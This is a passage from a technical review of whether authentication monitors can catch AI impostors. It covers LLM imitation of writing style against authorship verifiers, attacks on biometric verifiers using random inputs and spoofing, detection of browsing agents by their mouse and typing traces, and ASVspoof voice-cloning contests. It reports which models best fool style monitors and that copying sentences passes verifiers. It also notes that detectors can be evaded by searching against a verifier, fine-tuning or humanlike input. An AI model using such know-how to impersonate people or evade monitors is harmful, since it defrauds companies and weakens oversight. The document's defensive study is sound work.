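Wang and colleagues conclude that models still struggle with informal writing. That is fair when judging a writing assistant meant to sound like its user, but the blog results look worse for security. The verifiers were 91% accurate on genuine blog posts. If they made false acceptances and false rejections at equal rates, they accepted about 9% of posts by other people. They therefore accepted imitations about twice as often as posts by other people, even though blogs were the genre where the models did worst.

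Wang and colleagues gave the models two, four, six, eight or ten samples, and acceptance changed very little. In Mor and colleagues' game, an ideal attacker gains from every leaked sample until it has as many as it must present. These models couldn't use some of the information in their samples, so a more capable model might do better with the same ten emails. Choosing samples on the same topic as the new text lowered acceptance of emails from 95% to 81%, perhaps because a narrow selection shows fewer of the writer's habits.

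Samples did make the output look less like machine text. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI writing, classified 2% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's emails as human when the model had no samples and 54% when it had five. The corresponding figures for GPT-4o were 0.1% and 17%. Wang and colleagues think GPTZero may be tuned to OpenAI's models, which would explain why it detected GPT-4o's emails more often.

This weakens the earlier idea of requiring a message to pass both a style monitor and a machine-text monitor. In that example, only 3% of AI imitations passed both, assuming the monitors' errors were independent. Here the verifiers accepted 96% of Gemini's emails and GPTZero accepted 54%, so at least half of the emails must have passed both.

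### Copying that passes for imitation

Gupta and Ishihara tested newer models between December 2025 and January 2026. From 2,144 Amazon reviewers, they picked the 100 whose reviews were most consistent in style. Each model received three reviews by one person, totalling about 2,100 words, and had to write a new one about a kind of product not covered in the samples. It did this with two sets of samples and two prompts for each person, producing 400 reviews per model and 2,400 in all. One prompt was simple, and the other included instructions to pay attention to rhythm, vocabulary and tone and not to copy sentences or phrases.

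The verifier was LUAR, set at the threshold that best separated human authors. It accepted 32.5% of Gemini 3 Pro's imitations, 2.5% of Claude Opus 4.5's, 1.5% of Grok 4.1 Fast's and none from the other three models.

Gupta and Ishihara then checked how many sentences in the new reviews came word for word from the samples:

| Model | Success, simple prompt | Success, detailed prompt | Copied sentences, simple | Copied sentences, detailed |
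|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29% | 36% | 743 | 690 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 3% | 11 | 17 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3% | 0% | 38 | 2 |
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 0% | 0% | 13 | 1 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0% | 0% | 2 | 3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 0% | 34 | 47 |

For comparison, there were 58 exact matches between one half of each person's reviews and the other half. People do reuse sentences such as "happy with this purchase I would buy this again", but Gemini reused them more than ten times as often. It also changed single details in borrowed sentences. For example, it replaced "fitbit" with "the developers" in one reviewer's sentence, "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part". Grok and GPT 5.2 Pro almost stopped copying when told to, but the instruction made little difference to Gemini.

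Gupta and Ishihara conclude that Gemini's lead came largely from reusing text, and that Claude's few successes look more like real imitation of style. This distinction matters less to the company than to people studying what models can do, because a copied sentence does have the director's style. An impostor who changes the account number in an old payment instruction is making the same kind of edit as Gemini.

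If the company searches its archive for near-copies, it has to allow for the director's own stock phrases, which is why the human baseline is useful. The search would also miss anything the impostor copied from emails outside the archive, such as messages sent from a private account.

### What these results do to an EER

Gupta and Ishihara report that the average distances for same-person and different-person pairs were 2.46 standard deviations apart. If the distances are roughly normal with equal spreads, the formula Φ(−d/2) gives an EER of about 11%. A tester who had tried the verifier only on other people's reviews could honestly have reported that figure, but it would have greatly overstated how often five of the models passed, which was at most 2.5% of the time, and greatly understated how often Gemini did.

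So an EER measured with human impostors can be either too high or too low for AI impostors, and a company can't correct it by adding a safety margin. A margin large enough for Gemini would make the monitor look nearly useless against GPT 5.2. The direction of the error also depends on the verifier, and it differed between LUAR and LambdaG on the Enron emails.

Including AI systems in the test doesn't solve this if the tester reports only an average. The average success rate across the six models, weighted equally, is 6.1%. The threshold probably accepted about 7% to 10% of reviews by other people, so a tester looking only at averages would conclude that AI imitations were no more dangerous than human ones. But an impostor who has read the results would use Gemini and be accepted about a third of the time. Reporting a separate FAR for each model, all at the same threshold, would show the problem.

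The 32.5% overstates how well Gemini would do against a monitor set up for one person. Gupta and Ishihara used a single threshold, a distance of 0.265, for everyone. They had chosen writers whose own reviews were all closer together than that, so the threshold produced no false rejections on those reviews. It was far more lenient than these writers needed, since the distance between reviews by the same writer averaged 0.131. Gemini's imitations averaged 0.300. If the distances for Gemini's imitations were roughly normal, a threshold of 0.20 would have cut its success rate to about 10%. New reviews by the same people would probably be somewhat less consistent than the ones used to select them, so a stricter threshold would have falsely rejected some.

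### Writers who are easier to imitate

Consistent writers appear to be most at risk from deliberate imitation, whereas Doddington and colleagues' lambs were people whom others matched by accident. Gupta and Ishihara found that, for five of the six models, the more closely a person's reviews resembled one another, the closer the imitations came. The rank correlation was 0.66 for Gemini and about 0.5 for Claude. For DeepSeek, it was weaker and not statistically significant.

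Some of this is arithmetic, because a new text is on average farther from a scattered set of reviews than from a tight set with the same centre. Imitations of an inconsistent writer would therefore measure worse even if the model had done equally well. Gupta and Ishihara avoided a similar problem by measuring subject matter with tools unrelated to LUAR, but they measured consistency with LUAR itself.

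Consistency also helps the monitor. A director who always writes the same way rarely triggers false rejections, so the company can set a stricter threshold for that director. Whether such a director is safer overall depends on which effect is larger, and a test with one threshold for everybody can't show that.

An unusual style did not reliably protect writers from imitation. Gupta and Ishihara measured how far each writer was from the nearest other writers and found no significant relationship between that distance and any model's success at imitation. An eccentric style gives an imitator more to get wrong but also more obvious features to copy, and the two effects may cancel out. However, all 100 writers were unusually consistent, so the study provides little evidence about people who write more carefully to the board than to friends.

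Results also vary by genre. Wang and colleagues trained a separate classifier to list the people most likely to have written a text. For news articles, it linked nearly all the imitations to the journalist being imitated, probably because each journalist covered different topics. For emails, Reddit posts and blogs, its success varied much more between authors.

### Recognising the model behind the imitation

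An imitation that resembles the director's writing may still have features typical of the model that wrote it. Gupta and Ishihara's classifiers sorted reviews by source and did well using only counts of words and word pairs. The most useful features were everyday words, especially contractions. Several contractions, including "I've" and "don't", appear twice among the 20 most useful features, most likely because the classifier treated straight and curly apostrophes as different characters. If so, an email program that converted one kind to the other would remove part of the signal.

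Other tests also suggest that formatting and word choice help considerably in identifying which model wrote a text. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which a classifier named which of five chat systems had written a text with 97.1% accuracy. Shuffling the words reduced accuracy only to 88.9%. Formatting marks alone, such as headings and bullet points, gave 73.1% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. An impostor can remove formatting in seconds, but changing the model's word choice throughout a message would be much harder.

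Models from the same family are harder to tell apart. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026), a classifier had to choose between two such models, so guessing would be right half the time. Its accuracy was 92% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but only 72% for two 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama and 62% for Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters.

The newest models can do this without a special classifier. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single story, news article or opinion piece and asked which AI system had written it, with no list of candidates. For texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company 99.8% of the time, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon about 98%. They did much worse on texts from eight other companies, where Fable 5.2 was right 35%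 of the time. Naming the exact model was harder still, and Fable 5.2 did so for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026.

Some mistakes were systematic. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon all attributed almost every text by Kimi K3 to Claude. US agencies say Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes K3, trained it on Claude's output, and the two models share habits such as dry wit. A monitor that treated Claude's style as normal because the director uses Claude would therefore tend to treat Kimi K3's style as normal too.

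None of the writers in this test was trying to sound like a particular person, so the near-perfect figures for the three large companies would probably be lower for imitations. Gupta and Ishihara's classifiers, which sorted imitations, were less accurate and did worst on Gemini 3 Pro, the best imitator.

### Attackers and models that these tests leave out

In all these verifier tests, the models wrote their imitations without learning how the verifier scored them or being told to evade detection. A real impostor could download LUAR, generate many versions and send only the one that scored best. Zeng and Nini describe their own attacker as entry-level for this reason. None of the studies fine-tuned a model on the target's writing, although Sawant expects that closing the gap with human authors will take such training. Companies should therefore prepare for success rates at least as high as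 those above.

The texts were also much longer than many business messages. Gupta and Ishihara asked for reviews of 600 to 900 words, and the texts in Wang and colleagues' collections averaged more than 300 words.

Models have also improved since these tests. Zeng and Nini used GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, and the newest models in Gupta and Ishihara's study date from late 2025. Desai and colleagues ran a small imitation test on Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026. They gave it a Reddit username and the name of a forum, but no writing samples. The model wrote two comments in that user's style and then, in separate queries, tried to name the author of each comment.

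The results depended on whether Opus already knew the user. Desai and colleagues divided 565 accounts according to whether Opus said that the username was familiar and whether it could name the user from real comments:

| Familiar username? | Named from real comments? | Accounts | Named from at least one imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 166 | 74 (45%) |
| Yes | No | 219 | 9 (4%) |
| No | Yes | 31 | 5 (16%) |
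| No | No | 149 | 0 |

Opus had no list of names to choose from, so it could hardly have reached 45% by luck. For people who post a lot in public, the model's training data seems to serve the same purpose as the leaked samples in Mor and colleagues' game, so the impostor doesn't have to collect any. This may be true of a director who has published hundreds of articles or forum posts, but an impostor would probably have to supply samples for one whose writing is nearly all in private email.

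This is still weak evidence about a monitor, because the same model wrote the comments and judged them. Opus may reduce a user to a few features, perhaps a favourite topic and some mannerisms, and use the same features both to write the imitation and to judge it. A verifier enrolled on the user's real comments might detect everything missing from the imitation. The test also had no acceptance threshold, so it gives no FAR. Scoring the same imitations with LUAR or LambdaG, alongside real comments by the target and by other users of the same forum, would provide a FAR.

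## Experiments in which the impostor trains or searches

An impostor can sometimes get past a verifier without imitating anyone. In *On the Resilience of Biometric Authentication Systems against Random Inputs*, Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar (2020) rebuilt 16 verifiers for faces, voices, walking patterns and touchscreen swipes, then tested them with uniformly random inputs. One face verifier with an EER of 3% accepted 78% of the random inputs. Nine of the 16 verifiers accepted random inputs at a rate higher than their EER.

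These verifiers turn a photograph or recording into a fixed-length list of numbers, its features, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The attacker bypassed the camera or microphone and sent the verifier a list of random numbers. It needed to know the list's length and which account to claim, but nothing about the account's owner. Against the face verifier, it needed fewer than two attempts per success on average, whereas a false acceptance rate of 3% would suggest about 33.

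### The acceptance region

Zhao and colleagues explain the result with an imaginary verifier that uses only one feature. All the target user's samples fall below 0.5, and everybody else's fall above it. A classifier that accepts anything below 0.5 makes no errors on either group, so its EER is zero, but it would accept a random number between 0 and 1 half the time.

The acceptance region is the set of all inputs that a classifier accepts. Its size, as a share of all possible inputs, is the chance that a random input is accepted. The EER depends only on where the test samples fall, so it doesn't measure that size.

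Real samples take up hardly any of the feature space when there are many features. In the face data, which had 512 features, a user's own samples covered less than 10^(−97) of the space on average, so a random input would practically never land among them. Random inputs still succeed because training penalises a classifier only for mistakes on the samples it is given, so the empty space can fall on either side of its boundary.

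The location of the empty space depends on the type of classifier. Zhao and colleagues tried four types on the same faces and features. Two were support vector machines, which place a boundary as far as possible from the nearest samples on each side. The boundary is flat in the linear version and can curve in the radial one.

| Face verifier | EER | Random inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 5% | 15% |
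| Radial support vector machine | 4% | 1% |
| Random forest | 3% | 78% |
| Neural network | 9.5% | 10% |

A tester who ranked these by EER would have picked the random forest, which was by far the easiest to fool.

Acceptance rates also varied widely between people. The random forest for voices accepted only 1% of random inputs on average, but it accepted nearly all of them for one user. In simulated data, making one user's samples more variable greatly enlarged that user's acceptance region but raised the ordinary error rates only slightly. People whose samples vary more may therefore be more vulnerable to random inputs, whereas Gupta and Ishihara found that consistent writers were more vulnerable to deliberate imitation.

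Raising the threshold was not a reliable defence, because both kinds of support vector machine and some of the neural networks accepted random inputs almost as often at stricter thresholds.

Changing the training data worked much better. Zhao and colleagues retrained each classifier on equal numbers of genuine samples, other people's samples and artificial noise labelled as impostors. The random forest for faces had accepted most random inputs before retraining and accepted practically none afterwards. Its EER was 3% both times, so the EER did not reflect the improvement. After retraining, the acceptance rate for random inputs was below the EER for 14 of the 16 verifiers. The EER rose for only three, by at most five percentage points.

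The noise protected only against attacks that resembled it. When Zhao and colleagues submitted random images instead of random features, the linear face verifier accepted 12% of them before the retraining and 14% after. Adding features from random images and swipes to the training data reduced acceptance of such inputs to 3% or less in every case they tested.

This result comes from older, small classifiers trained on data from 30 to 118 people, so the percentages don't predict how a modern verifier would do. Some designs also seem much less vulnerable. In a simulation, a verifier that accepted only inputs close enough to the user's average sample let in almost no random inputs, though its EER was higher. LUAR works similarly when a tester sets a maximum distance between texts, as Gupta and Ishihara did.

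A message monitor has a further advantage, because random text wouldn't contain a usable payment instruction. The attack would matter mainly if the monitor accepted a list of style features from the sender's software. The monitor can avoid this by calculating the features from the message itself.

Searching can be more effective than random guessing. Zhao and colleagues cite an attack by Garcia and colleagues that trained a substitute for the verifier and succeeded up to 93% of the time against a system with a measured FAR of zero. All these verifiers answered only "accept" or "reject". Zhao and colleagues warn that a verifier that also reveals its score gives a searching attacker more information, so a company should keep its monitor's scores private.

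### Spoofing acceptance beside the EER

Later work has measured attacks that use information about the target. *Supervised and Unsupervised Alignments for Spoofing Behavioral Biometrics* (Thebaud, Le Lan and Larcher, 2024) studied an attacker who had stolen a verifier's unencrypted enrolment records and used them to forge speech or handwritten digits. The attacker knew what type of neural network the verifier used but couldn't query it.

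| Measure | Speech | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|
| EER against ordinary impostors | 2.31% | 12.72% |
| Forgeries accepted at the EER threshold | 94.40% | 54.64% |
| Forgeries accepted when the ordinary FAR is 1% | 90.81% | 0.55% |

The speech verifier accepted about 2% of ordinary impostors and 94% of forgeries at the same threshold. The EER doesn't measure the attack's success because it is calculated from ordinary impostors, who weren't trying to sound like anybody else.

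A single acceptance rate for forgeries can also mislead, because it describes only one threshold. At the EER threshold, both verifiers seem to perform very badly against forgeries. When the threshold was strict enough to lower the ordinary FAR to 1%, the handwriting verifier rejected nearly all the forgeries but also more of the genuine writing, while the speech verifier still accepted nine in ten forgeries. A company would need to know the acceptance rate at the threshold it intends to use.

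Some testers also calculate an EER on the forgeries alone, which measures whether forgeries of the same person resemble one another more than they resemble forgeries of other people. Thebaud and colleagues give the example of a voice converter that swaps every speaker's gender. Its output could have a good EER because the converted voices would remain distinct from one another, but it wouldn't fool a verifier.

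In their own speech results, the two measures moved in opposite directions. One set of forgeries had an EER of 2.16%, and the verifier accepted 6% of them at the stricter threshold. Another had a much worse EER of 12.96%, but the verifier accepted 91%. Sawant found a similar gap in text, where Qwen's imitations of one blogger clearly resembled each other but not the blogger's real posts.

Hiding the speech verifier from the attacker made little difference. An earlier attack that could query the verifier reached an acceptance rate of 99.74%, about five points higher than the attack that could not. Encrypting the enrolment records would be a better defence, since this attack depends on stealing them in readable form.

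These experiments don't show whether an attacker could reconstruct a writing style from a text verifier's records. *Masks and Mimicry* (Alperin et al., 2025) reports that impersonation by language models succeeded up to 78% of the time against an authorship verifier.

### Models trained on one writer's work

A language model can learn more about a writer from training than from a few samples in a prompt. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a chosen set of texts, such as one author's books. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared fine-tuning with prompting for 50 acclaimed authors, including Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie.

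Writers trained in leading US creative-writing programmes wrote passages of up to 450 words in the authors' styles. Three AI models did the same from prompts that contained instructions and examples. The researchers also fine-tuned a separate version of ChatGPT on the complete works of each of 30 of the authors. Readers then compared a human passage with an AI passage, without knowing which was which, and chose the one closer to the author's style. The readers were 28 people with creative-writing training and 516 college-educated members of the public.

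| Outcome for the AI passages | Prompted | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Trained readers preferred the style | about 29% | 74% |
| General readers preferred the style | about 51% | 80% |
| Pangram flagged the passage as AI | 97% | 3% |
| GPTZero flagged the passage as AI | 91% | 0% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues mostly report the readers' choices as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The ratio divides the AI passages' odds of winning by the human passages' odds. If AI wins 74% of the time, its odds are 74 to 26 and the human odds are 26 to 74, so the ratio is about 8. The two prompted figures in the table come from the same conversion. For trained readers, the ratio rose from 0.16 with prompting to 8.16 with fine-tuning. For general readers, it rose from 1.06, which is not significantly different from an even split, to 16.65.

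Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text, flagged nearly all the prompted passages, almost none of the fine-tuned ones, and no human passages in either case. Fine-tuning seems to have removed features that made the prompted passages detectable, such as a high density of clichés. If the fine-tuned result held for business email, a machine-text monitor would add almost nothing as a company's second check.

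The reader results are less informative about the style monitor because readers compared the AI passages with other people's imitations, not with the author's own writing. A model can beat a skilled human imitator and still differ from the author in ways that a verifier would detect. The study had no author verifier, so it gives neither an FAR nor an EER for these imitations.

Fine-tuning and generating the text cost between $25 and $276 per author, with a median of $81, so cost is unlikely to deter anyone planning a large fraud. At the prices Chakrabarty and colleagues assume, those totals correspond to roughly 0.9 million to 11 million tokens of training text. The researchers found almost no relationship between the amount of training text and readers' preference for the result.

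A director who writes 1,000 words of email each working day would take about three years to reach the bottom of that range. An intruder who copied the whole mailbox might therefore have enough material, but an ordinary correspondent probably wouldn't. The study didn't test amounts below 0.9 million tokens, so the threshold may be lower.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports the same reversal among expert readers, who strongly preferred human writing to prompted AI writing but not to the output of fine-tuned models. Many of the writers in the experiment were shaken to learn that they had preferred AI text. A company shouldn't count on experienced readers to notice AI text that its monitor misses.

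### How AI agents type, point and browse

Several experiments in 2026 tested whether traces other than writing can distinguish AI agents from people. When a director approves a payment by clicking a button, for example, there is no prose to analyse, but the company's system can record how the pointer reached the button, how quickly any text appeared and what kind of browser sent the request.

Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, built a website with three tasks: booking a flight, shopping and replying in a forum. They collected 1,000 runs from each of seven browsing agents, including ChatGPT Agent and Claude for Chrome, and 546 runs from 56 students. The students moved the mouse continuously, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked. The students also typed more slowly and much less evenly than the agents. Some agents pasted their text or filled in a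 field without pressing any keys.

A classifier that used only this behaviour sorted the runs into eight classes, one for people and one for each agent, with an F1 score of 0.999. When the researchers trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, F1 fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. The score also counts mistakes between one agent and another, so it doesn't measure how many agents would have passed as human.

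Adding details of the browser and computer, such as the screen size and installed fonts, raised F1 on unfamiliar tasks to between 0.93 and 0.97. F1 may be lower in a company, where an agent running on the director's laptop could have the same browser profile as the director. In the experiment, the agents ran on a few test machines or in the cloud, the students used their own computers, and no student shared a profile with an agent.

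Timing is also a problem, because the behavioural classifier's accuracy kept improving for about three minutes, while approving a payment can take a few seconds. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by also recording how each visitor's software set up its network connection, which a website can observe before the visitor does anything on the page. Using four features, a simple decision tree correctly identified people, conventional web crawlers and six agents every time. After only three requests, though, its F1 was just above 0.6.

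Existing defences did much worse than these classifiers. When Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria turned on the free bot controls from Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, only one of the seven agents failed to finish its tasks. That agent, Manus, was in Cloudflare's directory of bots that identify themselves, so Cloudflare may have blocked it for its declared identity rather than its behaviour.

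AI agents are hard to detect partly because many detectors learned to recognise an older kind of automation. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) trained four detectors to separate real people from simulated conventional bots, then tested them on 1,025 sessions of Claude using a browser. One detector caught every session, but the other three classified 30%, 35% and 39% of them as human. After the researchers added agents to the training data as a separate class, all three types of detector they tested caught every agent. As with Zhao and colleagues' random inputs, the main weakness was that the training data lacked this kind of impostor.

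A perfect detection rate can also be worthless. Choudhary and colleagues found that a classifier using one particular feature alone detected every agent at every level of disguise they tried, but only because it labelled everyone an agent, including all the people.

Their other classifiers did not have this defect, but making no errors on known agents does not solve the problem of the acceptance region. A classifier can perfectly separate the agents and people it has seen and still treat the space between them arbitrarily. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria acknowledge that theirs was not designed to recognise unfamiliar agents as new classes. Like Gupta and Ishihara's classifiers, it has to assign anything new to an existing class, which could be "human".

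Longer texts give a monitor more typing data. *Humanly* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a writing platform that records how a document is written and estimates whether a person typed it. In a test against an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its detector distinguished hand typing from automated typing. The researchers chose a threshold so that the detector would rarely accuse a person falsely, and it returns "inconclusive" when it has too little timing data. A message monitor could usefully do the same with a five-word approval, as long as staff then checked the approval some other way.

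### Agents built to look human

The agents in the *FP-Agent* experiment weren't trying to hide, and *FP-Agent* predicts an arms race as developers make agents behave more like people. Choudhary and colleagues tested several degrees of disguise, the strongest replaying mouse movements recorded from real people. Their three-class detectors still missed none of the 2,299 agent sessions.

The detectors succeeded because they relied on the stream of small input events rather than the pointer's path. The agents controlled the browser through Playwright, a common automation tool that doesn't produce the same stream as a physical mouse or scroll wheel, and making the pointer's path more realistic didn't change that. The signal therefore came from the automation software, not from how Claude reasons, and it could disappear if an agent used a different method of input, which the researchers didn't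 test.

The human sessions came from an older collection of recordings of people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block bots, while the agents did ten other kinds of web task. Choudhary and colleagues removed every feature that might reveal the task, and the detectors still caught all the agents. The difference in tasks is therefore unlikely to explain the separation between humans and agents, but different software recorded the two groups, which could account for some of it.

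Results on phones and keyboards are less reassuring. Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Turing Test on Screen* that making phone agents behave more like people defeated some simple detection rules, although trained classifiers still identified most of the agents. *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection* (2026) reports that attacks evaded five keystroke-based classifiers at least 99.8% of the time.

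That last figure is compatible with Choudhary and colleagues' perfect detection because the two detectors relied on different evidence. An agent can largely control its typing rhythm by choosing when to press each key, but it has less control over which events its automation software leaves out. A company should prefer evidence that an impostor can't easily change, and expect any check based on rhythm alone to weaken once impostors know about it.

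The choice of training data may matter here too. Lotto, Marchiori and Conti (2026), in *QUACK! Making the (Rubber) Ducky Talk*, trained detectors to distinguish human typing from several kinds of computer-generated typing. Success depended mainly on whether the training data covered sufficiently different kinds of generator, and less on the detector's complexity. More sophisticated forgeries weren't always harder to detect. The researchers analysed synthetic typing offline, without a physical device or an AI agent, so the result may not transfer directly to agents.

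Lotto and colleagues also point out that a detector of automated typing, unlike a verifier of one person's typing, must accept people it has never seen. An attacker can therefore succeed with any rhythm that looks human and doesn't have to match a particular user. Like a machine-text monitor, the detector would accept a colleague at the director's computer and reject the director's own agent.

To recognise the director, the company would have to enrol the director's typing and pointer movements, then measure an FAR against colleagues and agents that imitate those movements. Even a perfect match would show only that the director was at the keyboard, since the director could be retyping a message that an AI system had written.

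## Repeated public challenges with cloned voices

Most of the impostors in these experiments were tested against a monitor only once. Speech researchers have replaced their impostors every few years since 2015 in ASVspoof, a series of public contests named after automatic speaker verification and spoofing. The organisers gather real recordings, add fakes made with current voice-cloning software, and send the unlabelled recordings to research teams. Each team scores every recording, and the organisers calculate the error rates.

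The contests mainly test detectors, which judge whether a recording is real human speech. A verifier judges whether the recording comes from a particular person. The detector corresponds to the machine-text monitor in the earlier example, and the verifier corresponds to the style monitor.

### Five rounds of ASVspoof

The 2015 round used fakes made with text-to-speech software, which reads a text aloud in the target's voice, and voice conversion, which turns a recording of one person into another person's voice. The 2017 round switched to replay attacks, in which the attacker plays a recording of the target through a loudspeaker. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) gives the EER as the measure for both rounds. The 2019 round covered all three kinds of attack, but its replays took place only in simulated rooms.

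*ASVspoof 2021* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) acknowledges that the recordings in earlier rounds were unrealistically clean. For the 2021 round, the organisers sent speech over real telephone and internet lines and recorded replays in real rooms. They also added a deepfake task with audio compressed like that on social media and fakes from more than 100 generators.

The 2024 challenge, ASVspoof 5, made the impostors adaptive to some extent. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024) describe in *ASVspoof 5* how volunteers cloned voices, scored the clones on practice verifiers and detectors, and tuned their software to fool them. Some clones then went through a filter that attacks detectors (Malafide), one that attacks verifiers (Malacopula), or both. The clones that fooled the organisers' verifier least often became a greater threat after going through Malacopula. The source recordings also changed,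 from about 100 people in an anechoic chamber to over 4,000 people using many kinds of equipment.

| Round and task | Impostors | Main measure | Best entry's EER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, synthetic and converted speech | 13 generators | Tandem cost (t-DCF) | 0.2% |
| 2021, telephone | The same 13 generators, over phone and internet lines | Tandem cost (t-DCF) | 1.32% |
| 2021, deepfake | Over 100 generators, compressed audio | EER | 15.64% |
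| ASVspoof 5, restricted training data | 16 attacks, some with filters | Detection cost | 8.61% |
| ASVspoof 5, outside data allowed | The same 16 attacks | Detection cost | 2.59% |

The 2019 figure comes from Bonastre and colleagues. A separate contest, *RADAR Challenge 2026* (2026), tests detectors on real and fake speech in four languages after media processing that the teams haven't seen. More than 60 teams registered. The organisers went back to ranking entries by EER, partly because it is simple and earlier contests had used it.

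### Why the best EERs do not form a trend

The generators, the genuine recordings and the training rules all changed between rounds. The nearly 80-fold rise in the last column between 2019 and 2021, and the partial fall afterwards, therefore don't by themselves show that detectors got worse and then partly recovered.

In ASVspoof 5, allowing teams to use outside data and pretrained speech models lowered the best EER from 8.61% to 2.59%. The team whose work *ASASVIcomtech* (2024) describes had an EER of 28.41% without these resources and 5.02% with them. Its restricted entry had scored 18.63% in a preliminary phase that used only part of the test data.

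*Tackling Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification with Multi-Model Fusion* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2022) reports an EER of 0.83% for the detector design AASIST on the 2019 data. The same design had an EER of 29.12% as a baseline in ASVspoof 5, which was a much harder test.

After the 2021 contest, researchers reduced the EER on its deepfake recordings from 15.64% to 2.85%, using pretrained models that the rules had forbidden. Because the recordings were the same, the lower EER shows that detectors improved, but against generators that were already several years old.

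Much of the 15.64% had little to do with the fakes. In a preliminary phase of the deepfake task, the best detector had an EER below 1%. The final test added genuine and fake speech from two other collections, the Voice Conversion Challenges of 2018 and 2020. Liu and colleagues separated the effects of the two additions for the winning detector:

| Genuine recordings | Fake recordings | EER |
|---|---|---|
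| ASVspoof 2019 | ASVspoof 2019 | 0.33% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | All | 0.55% |
| 2020 collection | All | 16.98% |
| 2018 collection | All | 23.39% |

Adding dozens of unfamiliar generators hardly affected the EER. Replacing the genuine recordings with those from 2018 made it about 40 times higher.

Silence seems to be part of the reason. The genuine 2019 recordings, unlike the text-to-speech fakes, often began or ended with a long pause. Liu and colleagues tried scoring recordings only by their proportion of silence. This gave an EER of 10.36% when the genuine recordings came from the 2019 collection, and 44% or 51% when they came from the other two. A detector trained on the 2019 data could therefore have learned to rely on pauses. When the organisers cut the silences out, the ten best detectors performed worse, particularly against text-to-speech. In ASVspoof 5, the organisers trimmed the silence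 from both ends of every test recording.

### Three EERs for one verifier

A bank that identifies callers by voice has to keep out other people as well as cloned voices. The spoofing-aware speaker verification (SASV) challenge of 2022 was for systems that do both. It used the 2019 ASVspoof data. *SASV 2022* (Jung, Tak and colleagues, 2022) defines three EERs for each system. All three use the same genuine trials, in which the right person speaks. The impostors are other people in the first EER, synthetic or converted voices in the second, and both in the third.

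*Baseline Systems for the First Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification Challenge* (Shim, Tak and colleagues, 2022) gives these figures for ECAPA-TDNN, a leading verifier, and for two ways of combining it with AASIST. The figures for AASIST alone come from Wu and colleagues.

| System | EER against other speakers | EER against synthetic speech | EER against both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier alone | 1.63% | 30.75% | 23.83% |
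| Detector alone | 49.24% | 0.67% | 24.38% |
| Sum of the two scores, after rescaling | 1.66% | 1.76% | 1.71% |
| Neural network combining both | 11.48% | 0.78% | 6.37% |

The verifier was trained to tell almost 6,000 celebrities apart, using recordings that contained no fakes. A good clone copies the features the verifier uses to recognise a speaker, so the 1.63% figure is a poor guide to how well it will reject clones. Its EER against individual generators ranged from 1.85% to 60.71%. An EER above 50% means that the fakes tended to score higher than the target's own recordings.

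The detector has the opposite weakness, doing no better than chance at rejecting other people because their voices are real. Yet its combined EER is almost the same as the verifier's, so a reader who saw only the last column would think the two systems were about equally good at the same job.

The combined figure also doesn't show that the verifier accepts synthetic voices far more often than other speakers. At the combined threshold, the verifier rejects 23.83% of genuine trials. This threshold is stricter than the one for the first EER, so the verifier accepts at most 1.63% of other speakers. It is more lenient than the one for the second, so the verifier accepts at least 30.75% of synthetic voices. Across all impostor trials the acceptance rate is also 23.83%, which is the average of these two rates weighted by how many trials of each kind the organisers included.

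In the earlier worked example, a tester could raise or lower the EER without changing the monitor, by changing the share of AI imitations among the impostor trials. The example assumes that ordinary impostors score 0 on average, AI imitations 1.5 and the director 3. The EER is then 6.7% if the test contains no imitations, 8.9% if a tenth of the impostor trials are imitations, 16.2% if half are and 22.7% if all are.

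Combining the two systems worked only if their scores were on similar scales. The verifier's score lies between −1 and 1, while the detector's raw score is unbounded and can outweigh it. Adding the raw scores gave a combined EER of 19.31%. Mapping the detector's score to the range from 0 to 1 before adding reduced this to 1.71%. Zhang, Zhu and Duan (2022), in *A Probabilistic Fusion Framework for Spoofing Aware Speaker Verification*, achieved an EER of 1.53% by mapping both scores to that range, multiplying them and retraining part of the detector.

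The neural network rejected fakes well but lost much of the verifier's ability to tell people apart. Its combined EER is 6.37% in the table, but Jung and colleagues report 6.54% and Wu and colleagues report 8.75%.

The winning entry had a combined EER of 0.13%, and Jung and colleagues hoped that such results would ease worries about spoofing. But all the trials came from the 2019 data, on which detectors already did very well.

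The SASV challenge's EER against synthetic speech differs slightly from the EER used in ASVspoof. *SASV Challenge 2022* (2022) explains that an ASVspoof detector judges a single recording, so anybody's real voice counts as genuine, whereas an SASV system compares a recording with the target's enrolment. On the 2019 data, AASIST scores 0.83% by the ASVspoof definition and 0.67% by the SASV one.

### Scoring the detector and the verifier together

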